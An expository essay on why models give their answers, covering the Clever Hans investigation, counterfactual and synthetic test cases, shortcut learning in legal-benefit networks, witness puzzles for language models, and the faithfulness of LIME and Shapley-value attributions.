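# Why a model gave its answer: synthetic test cases, varying outputs and the limits of explanation

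## What it means to ask why a model gave an answer

Research on explaining AI decisions tries to establish which facts in the input affected a system's output, and whether the reasons given for the output are the ones that produced it. People ask this about models that approve loans, screen job applicants or decide legal questions, because a model that is right about one person for the wrong reasons may be wrong about the next. A model's answers alone rarely show how it reached them, since many different procedures can lead to the same answer. Researchers therefore construct inputs that differ in only one respect and check whether the output changes.

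A well-known early use of this method was the investigation of Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Mr. von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher. Hans seemed to add, read numerals, know the calendar and name musical tones, even for strangers when his master was absent. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no sign of deliberate trickery and left open whether the horse could think. The psychologist Carl Stumpf led a closer investigation that October and November. Pfungst (1911), Stumpf's co-worker, ran the experiments and recorded them in *Clever Hans*.

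The decisive control was to ask Hans questions whose answers the questioner did not know. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the numeral Pfungst held up, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when they repeated each sum with the total known. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on the horse being tired or out of sorts.

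Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking the question, which started the tapping, and raised their heads with a tiny jerk when the count was right, which stopped it. Pfungst could control the tapping by making the same movements on purpose.

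Before that control, the questioner always knew the answer, so every correct answer was equally consistent with the horse doing arithmetic and with it watching the questioner. More demonstrations of the same kind could not have distinguished between the two explanations. Pfungst's trials identified the cue, but they did not show how the horse's brain processed the questioner's head movement and made the hoof stop.

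### Three questions in one word

Asking why a model gave an answer can mean asking several questions, and their answers can differ. In an invented loan file, the applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, pays 900 on existing debts, has held her job for two years and lives in a poor district, which her postcode identifies. A language model reads the file, declines the loan and writes that her debt payments are too high for her income.

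Asking why a model gave an answer can mean asking which inputs change the output. Suppose a tester lowers the debt payments in a file from 900 euros to 300, and the model still declines. She then restores the original payments and swaps the postcode for one across town, and the model approves, so the postcode made the difference for this file.

One can also ask what reasons the model states. It stated the debts.

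Swapping the postcodes does not show what the network computed from them. The network may have used the postcode to estimate how often people in the district default, or it may have treated the postcode as a sign of the applicant's ethnic origin. Either computation would produce the same pair of decisions. The difference may matter a great deal to a lawyer, but finding out which one took place requires examining the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

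These answers can also be linked. If the model writes its sentence about debt before it decides, that sentence becomes part of the text it bases its decision on and may make a refusal more likely. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that reasoning text can affect a model's behaviour without straightforwardly explaining its internals. The postcode in the loan file might lead the model to emphasise debt, which might then lead it to refuse. A tester who deleted the sentence and got an approval would have found a cause of the refusal but missed the influence of the postcode.

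Even the question about inputs, which looks the easiest, can be answered wrongly if we test one input at a time. A stricter model might refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed a quarter of income, and also anyone from the poor district. The applicant fails on both counts, so the model still refuses her if we change only her debts or only her postcode. Neither edit reveals that both facts count against her, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it seems that an input doesn't matter.

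### Cases that pull causes apart

The bank's archive of real applications would not have served the tester well, because the facts in real files are correlated. People in poor districts tend to have lower incomes and smaller savings, so comparing approved with declined files cannot show which of these facts affected the decisions. A synthetic case is an invented input whose facts the tester sets, so she can vary one and hold the others fixed. Two versions of a case that are meant to differ in only one fact form a counterfactual pair. Macar and colleagues use a common design of this kind, in which a model decides whether to interview a job candidate. The résumé stays the same while the name varies among four that would suggest to readers a white or Black woman or man.

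Such pairs matter because models often learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but is no reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a decision rule based on such a feature, and gives the example of a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three give the same answers on new pictures made in the same way, so the network's score on those pictures can't be used to tell which rule it follows. When the shapes are moved to other corners, the rules no longer all give the same answer.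 The network turns out to have used position, and its accuracy falls to that of guessing.

Geirhos and colleagues list the Clever Hans effect among the older names for the problem. They also concede that the intended rule lies "in the eye of the beholder", which matters more for postcodes than for moons. A lender may consider a postcode a good reason for a decision because it predicts default, while a regulator may call it a shortcut around the applicant's own record. A counterfactual pair can show that the postcode affects the answer, but whether it should depends on the rationale, the rule or set of facts that would justify the decision. Somebody has to supply that rationale from outside the model.

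### How a language model arrives at an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network repeats the process with the longer text.

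How much chance enters the choice depends on a setting called temperature. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and τ the temperature, then

p(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ).

In the January 2026 draft of the book, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of just four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". At a temperature of 1, the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the choice becomes greedy, meaning that the program always takes the most probable token. The same text should then always produce the same continuation, although in practice small numerical differences between runs can change it.

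Many current models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. The models in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) put this text between special tags and try out several hypotheses there before giving a final answer. For the loan file, the decision comes last, as a few tokens whose probabilities depend on the file and on everything the model has written since reading it. One run may start with the steady job and another with the debts, so the same model can reach opposite decisions on the same file.

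If the applicant then asks why, the model generates reasons the same way it generated the refusal, by continuing a text that now includes the file, the refusal and the question. Because it was trained on human writing, it will probably give the kind of reasons people give when they refuse loans. Nothing in this process guarantees that those reasons include the factors that made a refusal more likely.

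### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that the literature had often mixed up. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what drove the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than if she had no explanation.

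Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. If raters already knew how the model reached its decision, they would not need the explanation, and without that knowledge they can judge only how reasonable it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing explanations with the reasons an expert would have given, because an explanation of a mistaken decision should describe the mistake.

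Better decisions by users who see an explanation also don't show that it reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that displays attributions, scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

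Von Osten's sincere but false explanation of Hans's answers is a real case of the same gap. He believed that Hans heard questions the questioner spoke only inwardly, and he had experiments to support this. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 trials where von Osten thought he had blocked the sound, and none wrong in 28 trials where he thought sound could pass. When Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial, Hans answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked, and gave just as many correct answers when Pfungst did not ask the question even inwardly. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

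Jacovi and Goldberg found in 2020 that faithfulness had no agreed formal definition, only assumptions on which the various tests relied. Some tests rely on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Others rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The stricter lending model above violates this second assumption, because the effect of removing the debts depends on the postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg do not vouch for these assumptions. They argue that any explanation simplifies and so must go wrong on some inputs, which makes a single counterexample a poor reason to discard a method. They think it is better to ask how faithful the method is, for which tasks and on which kinds of input.

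### What one comparison leaves open

An edit to a text changes more than one thing. A new name on a loan file may alter the applicant's apparent sex, ethnic origin, age and class. A new sentence about her employment changes the fact reported, but also the length and wording, which can shift the probabilities too. Pfungst had a similar problem, because blinders irritate a horse as well as block its view. He left them on in both conditions and had the questioner step in and out of sight. The equivalent control for text is a version reworded without changing any facts. The main dispute of 2026 was over how many reported effects remain after applying this control.

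An edit can also change less than the tester supposes. Before Pfungst had large blinders, he had to use small ones and other makeshifts, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had seen around them. Hans was right in 72% of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse hardly needed to see. A tester could make the same mistake by deleting a postcode from a file that still names the applicant's local bank branch, since the branch also indicates where the applicant lives.

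A decision can also change by chance. Suppose the model approves a file with a probability of 0.45 on every run. Two runs of that same file will give different decisions about half the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.5). A tester who runs each version of a counterfactual pair once therefore learns almost nothing from seeing the decision change. Even with 100 runs of each version, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the approval rates is within the normal range of chance variation.

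Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling, but the output still doesn't show how probable the answer was. Suppose a model answers immediately with one token, "approve" or "decline". An edit that lowers the probability of approval from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the decision, while a much larger drop, from 0.95 to 0.55, leaves it unchanged. With a chain of thought, the tester sees only one of the many paths the model could have taken. Macar and colleagues argue that one path is too little to support claims about causes. Nobody can write down the full distribution of paths, so they estimate it by resampling, which means stopping the reasoning at a chosen sentence and letting the model continue from there many times. In the loan file, one would rerun the model from just before the sentence about debt and from just after it, and compare the share of refusals.

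## Artificial legal cases and accurate networks that missed the rules, 1993–2025

A lender who tests a model on real applications rarely has a complete statement of the rule the model should have learned. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit and its rules, then writing a program that generated decided cases. He was interested in the claim that a neural network could learn open-textured legal concepts, whose boundaries the law leaves partly undefined, from decided cases without an expert's help. In a real area of law with no agreed rule, he could not have checked what a network had learned.

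The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

1. The applicant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
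6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve features of a case bear on these conditions: age, sex, the five contribution years, marriage to the patient, absence, capital, type of patient and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, which have no effect on the outcome, to see whether they would mislead the networks. Some of the relevant features matter only in combination. Sex makes a difference only between the ages of 60 and 65, and a long distance counts against the spouse of an in-patient but in favour of the spouse of an out-patient.

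The program produced 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each condition, it generated 200 ineligible cases by making them fail that condition and filling in everything else at random. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers of units between input and output. On 2,000 new cases from the same program, they decided 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% correctly. He thought this might be good enough even for a legal application.

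To see what the decisions depended on, he took applicants who satisfied the five other conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100, once for men and once for women. With one or two hidden layers, the output stayed close to 1, meaning "eligible", even at very low ages, so these networks would have classed a child as eligible for a pensioner's benefit. Only the network with three hidden layers, the least accurate of the three, took age and sex into account, but its pension ages were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. Distance and type of patient made practically no difference to any network's output.

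### How random cases concealed two missing conditions

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, call Bench-Capon's first kind of data type A. They note that an ineligible type A case fails 4.1 of the six conditions on average, whereas an ineligible case in type B data fails exactly one.

Suppose the program has made a 40-year-old woman ineligible because of her age. For a type A test, it draws her other values at random, so she might have £7,200 in capital and two years of contributions. A network that ignores age would still refuse her because of her capital, and the test would count the refusal as correct. With the value ranges that Steging and colleagues use, the probability is 0.5 that she is the patient's spouse, 0.5 that she is in the country, 0.3 that her capital is low enough and 0.1875 that she has paid enough contributions. The probability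 that she meets all four conditions is the product of these, about 1.4%. A network that ignores both age and distance would therefore decide nearly 99% of such applicants correctly.

For a type B test, the program makes the same woman the wife of an in-patient 20 miles away. She now lives in Britain, has £1,000 in capital and has paid five years of contributions. Only her age disqualifies her, so the network approves her, which is counted as an error.

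Bench-Capon explained his networks' high scores with a similar calculation that assumed a randomly filled condition fails half the time. A network that has learned four conditions rejects all 800 cases designed to fail one of those four. It wrongly accepts any of the remaining 400 that satisfy all four, which has a probability of 1/16. That gives 25 errors in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 98.95%, which is almost exactly what the real networks scored.

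When he tested the networks on type B cases, accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. The two missing conditions explain only part of the drop, because a network that ignored them but applied the other four perfectly would score 83% on a test with equal numbers of eligible and ineligible people. The networks must also have approved some people who failed only one of the four conditions they seemed to have learned.

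Bench-Capon next trained new networks on type B cases. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two scored about 98% on type B tests and responded to age and distance in roughly the right way. They put the pension age at 45 for women and 50 for men, which was 15 years too low but kept the correct five-year gap. On the original type A test, the new network with one hidden layer scored 99.25%, the same as the earlier one. That score alone could not distinguish the network that ignored age from the one that used it, and Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

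Whether this matters in practice depends on which kind of data real cases resemble. Bench-Capon thought people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real refusals might depend on one or two conditions, as in type B. But that assumes claimants have some understanding of the rules. A developer who does not know the conditions also cannot tell which kind of data she has.

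He also tried to read the rule off a network. The raw weights did not show that sex mattered more than some of the noise features. He then trained a network in reverse, with the decision as input and the features as outputs, so that a feature unrelated to eligibility should come out near 0.5. Marriage to the patient came out at 0.995 and absence at 0.016, which is right. But two noise features were further from 0.5 than sex was, and distance and type of patient stayed close to it, at 0.56 and 0.409. An eligible applicant can live at any distance and have a spouse of either patient type, as long as the two values fit together, so no list of single features could have shown that condition.

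Bench-Capon acknowledged that a benefit with six sharp conditions seems open-textured only to someone who does not know the conditions. He reports that he also ran similar experiments with blurred thresholds and got broadly the same results.

### The replication of 2021

The 1993 networks were small and had little training data by later standards, so better tools might have removed the problem. Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modern software library and networks of the same shape. They generated data, trained and tested 50 times for each setting, and averaged the results. They also turned Bench-Capon's plots into test sets, each targeting one condition. In the age-gender set, every applicant satisfies the five other conditions, so age and sex alone decide the outcome. The patient-distance set isolates the sixth condition in the same way.

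The table gives mean accuracies in percent, with ranges across the three networks. The second column, derived from the value ranges in the replication, counts the ineligible training cases that satisfy the four other conditions. These are the only cases a network gets wrong if it leaves out age and distance.

| Training data | Cases that only age or distance rules out | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender set | Patient-distance set |
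|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 cases | about 6 | 98.9–99.0 | 71.0–72.6 | 50.5–53.2 | 50.0–50.1 |
| Type A, 50,000 cases | about 120 | 99.8 | 81.0–83.5 | 60.2–65.0 | 64.2–66.5 |
| Type B, 2,400 cases | 400 | 94.0–96.1 | 86.3–90.5 | 83.8–86.4 | 74.6–85.8 |
| Type B, 50,000 cases | about 8,300 | 99.0–99.6 | 97.5–98.5 | 96.7–98.5 | 95.7–97.2 |

After training on 2,400 type A cases, the networks did no better on the dedicated sets than a rule that ignores the applicant. Approving everyone scores 50% on the patient-distance set, and refusing everyone scores 57.5% on the age-gender set, higher than any of these networks scored. Training on 50,000 type A cases helped only moderately, because a network could decide nearly all of the added cases without age or distance. Training on 2,400 type B cases improved results on both conditions more than training on 50,000 type A cases. The output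 changed at the correct ages, 60 and 65, only after training on 50,000 type B cases.

In 1993, the ordinary test failed to separate good networks from bad ones, and in the replication it gave the bad ones higher scores. Training on 2,400 type B cases lowered accuracy on the type A test from about 99% to between 94% and 96%, so a developer who chose by that test alone would have kept the networks that ignored two conditions.

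The networks could represent the missing rules. Steging and colleagues also built a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no noise features. After training on 50,000 type A cases for this benefit, the networks scored over 99% on the age-gender set and about 98% on the patient-distance set. An ineligible applicant for the simplified benefit can fail at most two conditions, so a network can get far fewer refusals right by relying on a different condition.

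### A real law with the same gap

The results might have been specific to the fictional benefit, so Steging and colleagues next studied Dutch tort law. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code specify when someone must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. The researchers expressed the articles as five conditions on ten yes-or-no features, which allow 1,024 cases. One condition, imputability, requires the act to be attributable to the person, for instance because he was at fault.

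Networks trained on 5,000 cases, drawn from all 1,024 possibilities, learned the law almost perfectly. In the more realistic setup, networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. They scored 98% to 99% on a general test in which half of the cases carried a duty to repair. But on dedicated test cases where the act was not imputable and every other condition held, the network with three hidden layers gave a mean output of 0.875 instead of the correct 0.

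Steging and colleagues take this to mean that the network wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of those cases. But their accuracy figure for the same network and set, 91.45%, implies an error rate of about 68%, because only 16 of the 128 cases are not imputable and the network made no mistakes on the rest. On either figure, the network usually assigned responsibility for acts that the law does not impute to the person.

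The general test could hardly have revealed this, because only 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair fail on imputability alone. A network that ignored imputability and got everything else right would still score about 99.1%.

### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues developed a three-step method from these experiments. The tester first measures ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high enough. She then uses expert knowledge to design dedicated test sets for selected parts of the rationale. Finally, she measures the system's accuracy on those sets and compares its outputs with the expected pattern, such as a jump at age 60. The researchers compare this to unit testing in software, where programmers check each component on inputs with known answers. The method uses only a system's answers, so it works for any kind of model, and developers can learn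 from a failed test which cases to add to the training data.

The main drawback of this method is that somebody must already know the rule. As Bench-Capon admitted, this removes much of the original appeal of neural networks, because the developer again needs the expert the network was supposed to replace. But the tester does not need to know the whole rule. A benefits officer who could not write down every condition may still be sure that a ten-year-old should not receive a pensioner's benefit, and that is enough to build an age test. Researchers who test explanation methods often create a known rule instead, by planting a shortcut in the training data.

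A good result also covers only the conditions the tester thought of. A network that ignored the capital limit could pass both the age-gender set and the patient-distance set, because every applicant in those sets has capital within the limit. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet specify how to construct the sets.

Attribution methods score every feature, so the tester doesn't have to pick one. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, tried two widely used ones, SHAP and LIME, and found that a network can be accurate and rely on the relevant features but still lack a sound rationale. The 1993 network that put the pension age at 45 for women and 50 for men, for example, used age and sex but with the wrong thresholds.

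### Witness puzzles for language models

Users get a language model already trained, on too much text for anyone to count the cases as in the table above. A tester can still generate questions whose answers follow from a known rule. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) did this with puzzles about witnesses. Each puzzle includes an instruction to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. If Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying, the model should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, Alice is credible again.

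In a single chain of this kind, the first claim stands only when the number of witnesses is odd. The tester can make the puzzle harder by adding witnesses. A program fills in the details from 474 names and 90 statements, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular puzzle in training.

Steging and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2024. They gave six of them 2,500 puzzles with chains of 1 to 25 witnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77% correctly, GPT-4o 72%, and the other four between 54% and 65%. Always believing the first witness would have scored 52%. The seventh model, o1-preview, which OpenAI presented as a reasoning model, cost more to run and was given only 75 puzzles, all of which it solved.

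Separating odd from even chains worked like a dedicated test set. Most models did much better on odd chains, where believing the first witness gives the right answer. GPT-4o almost always solved puzzles with two witnesses but did poorly on even chains of four or more. The models often justified a wrong answer by writing that nobody had corroborated the accusation, which the puzzle does not require. A bias towards the first claim would explain both the gap in scores and these justifications, but the researchers scored only the answers and did not investigate how the models reached them.

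In a harder version, several chains of accusations lead back to the first witness, and her claim stands only if every chain contains an even number of accusers. The correct answer was "yes" in only 8.85% of the 2,540 puzzles, so a model could have scored 91% by always answering "no". None of the six models did that well. GPT-4o got 95% of the "yes" puzzles right, but only 15% of its "yes" answers were correct because it often said "yes" in the other puzzles too.

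Shuffling the statements doesn't change the logic, but it changed the results. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52% to 75%, probably because the main claim no longer came first in most puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 87% to 90%, but the share of "yes" puzzles it solved fell from 79% to 35%. (The published table swaps the precision and recall columns for the unshuffled puzzles, as its accuracy figures show.) Accuracy alone doesn't reflect this drop, so the researchers prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of error into account and is about 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. By that measure, Claude fell from 49 to 32.

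The researchers also gave o1-preview 262 of the harder puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. It made mistakes on 22, and in all 22 it believed a first witness it should have rejected.

Models sometimes solved one puzzle and failed another that had the same structure but different names. Steging and colleagues call this brittle reasoning, but they did not control for chance variation between runs, so the names may not have been responsible. Whether unstable answers disqualify a model from legal work is a separate dispute. The researchers thought newer models might solve these particular puzzles, so they made the difficulty adjustable.

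### Comparing a stated ranking with the effect of deletion

The witness puzzles have a known rule, but the models are not asked what they relied on. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, ask for both decisions and reasons. Their test, STaDS, presents a table as text, with one case per row, and the model fills in the missing outcomes. In a separate prompt, the model ranks the features by importance. Li and colleagues then get a second ranking by deleting one feature at a time from every row and measuring how much the model's performance drops. They compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

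They ran nine models on 15 datasets. Most of these hold real records, such as income, credit or reoffending data, so there is no known rule behind the outcomes. The artificial ones include the three MONK problems. The best model for each of these three got only 64% to 76% of the cases right, even with labelled examples in the prompt.

Many stated rankings bore little relation to the effects of deletion. On a dataset about diabetes, GPT-4.1-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the statistical association between each feature and the disease, but −0.10 with the effects of deletion. The ranking showed which features tend to go with diabetes, but apparently not which ones the model's own predictions depended on. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it was plausible but not faithful.

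The evidence is weaker for most other combinations of model and dataset. On the income data, the correlations ranged from −0.55 for Mistral-7B to 0.55 for Gemma-4B, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. On a dataset of iris flowers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance, since there were only four features to rank and the p-value was 0.20. Li and colleagues still count the model as both accurate and faithful on that dataset.

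The deletion ranking is also an uncertain standard. On the income data, the effects of deleting different features from GPT-4.1-mini's input had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, so small random changes in its answers could have reordered them. Because Li and colleagues measure the loss of performance, they can also miss features that strongly affect the decisions. If deleting a feature turns ten correct decisions into errors and ten errors into correct decisions, accuracy stays the same and the feature appears to have no influence, although deleting it changed twenty decisions.

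## Scoring the importance of each input and testing the scores, 2016–2026

Li and colleagues deleted one feature at a time, which misses features that can each produce the same answer alone. In the stricter lending model, for example, either the debts or the postcode is enough for a refusal, so deleting only one does not change the outcome. LIME and SHAP, the two attribution methods that Steging and colleagues tried, address this by removing inputs in many different combinations.

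### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs only a model's answers. It approximates the model near one input with a linear formula short enough for a person to read. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make thousands of variants of the text by deleting random sets of words.
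2. Run the model on each variant and record the probability of the answer in question.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the more the variant resembles the original.
4. Pick a small number of words, K, and fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of these words are present. The coefficients are the words' scores.

If f(z) is the model's probability for variant z, g(z) the formula's prediction and π(z) the weight, the formula should minimise

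Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here D is the distance between the variant and the original text x, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The stricter lending model shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. A tester replaces the high debts, the postcode, both or neither with harmless values, and records a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The model refuses in three of the four variants. With equal weights, the best linear formula starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for high debts and 0.5 for the postcode. Both facts now get a positive score, but the formula predicts 1.25 instead of 1 for the real applicant, because no linear formula can express a rule in which either fact is enough for refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear for any linear formula to be faithful, even close to the input. They suggest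 measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user.

One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing many such features lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 94.0% to 88.6%, but raised it on newly collected web pages about religion from 57.3% to 69.0%. As with some of the welfare-benefit networks, the worse model scored higher on the ordinary test.

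Ribeiro and colleagues also ran LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten known words per text, and it recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models. But its scores are still estimates, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting introduces several sources of uncertainty.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as players. Let *v*(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Start with no known features and add them one at a time, recording how much *v* changes when feature *i* joins. The average of this change over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value:

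φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ *v*(S ∪ {i}) − *v*(S) ].

M is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The values of all features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Since M features have 2ᴹ subsets, programs such as SHAP usually approximate the sum.

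In the stricter lending model, the first bad fact added raises *v* from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each fact comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

The formula doesn't specify what it means for only some features to be known. One can intervene, fixing the known features at their actual values and drawing the others from the data independently of them. Or one can condition, averaging only over cases in the data that share the known values. The two methods give the same scores when the features are independent but can give different ones when the features are correlated.

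For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. The table shows the calculation of both kinds of score for the input (1, 1).

| | Intervening | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| *v* with no feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *v* with x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| *v* with x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| *v* with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 |
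| Score of x₂ | ½(0 + 0) = 0 | ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 |

The difference comes entirely from the row where only x₂ is known. If x₂ is set to 1 by intervention, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if x₂ is observed to be 1 in the data, x₁ must also be 1.

A second model, h(x₁, x₂) = x₂, gives the same output as f on every case in the data. Intervening gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.5, so it distinguishes h from f, while conditioning still gives 0.25 to each input. But intervening can distinguish the models only by running them on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur. A model has not been trained on such inputs, and its output on them may have little to do with how it treats real people.

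### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. Intervening gives scores that are true to the model, because a feature absent from the formula always gets zero. Conditioning spreads credit among features that carry the same information, which makes its scores true to the data.

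They first trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Intervening gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditioning gave it some importance because it is correlated with features the model did use. Conditioning could therefore help an auditor who suspects that a lender has left out ethnic origin but kept a postcode that stands in for it, although Chen and colleagues note that the auditor could also find the stand-in by checking correlations directly.

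Next they trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, β(x − μ), which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to the average.

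Chen and colleagues found a case where conditional scores did better than interventional ones. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model designed to use few features, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. But the interventional ranking also improved when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so the choice of model caused part of the problem.

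An applicant who asks why this lender's model refused her is asking about the model, and that is a reason to use intervention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend intervention for almost all purposes because, they argue, conditioning confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning for risk management, because intervention can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. Conditioning is also harder in practice, because someone has to estimate how the unknown features depend on the known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage compared with intervention. Readers therefore can't tell what the "Shapley values" in a report mean unless it says which kind they are.

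### Features that help without predicting anything

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to attribution methods in general, arguing that most popular ones give high scores to suppressor variables. These are features that improve a prediction although they have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure also rises with age for reasons unrelated to the disease. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then affects the model's output, although age alone does not help predict the disease.

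Their simplest example has an outcome y, an unrelated feature x₂ and a second feature x₁ = y − x₂. A model can recover y perfectly by computing x₁ + x₂. Suppose y and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both are 1 for a particular patient, so x₁ is 0. Intervening gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.5, so the feature unrelated to the disease receives the entire score. Conditioning gives each feature 0.25, so choosing the other kind of Shapley value doesn't solve the problem here.

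Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard called the statistical association property, which requires that a method mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. By their account, LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and several gradient-based methods fail it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many popular methods perform poorly when suppressor variables are present. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for the scores that common methods give in a linear case with two features.

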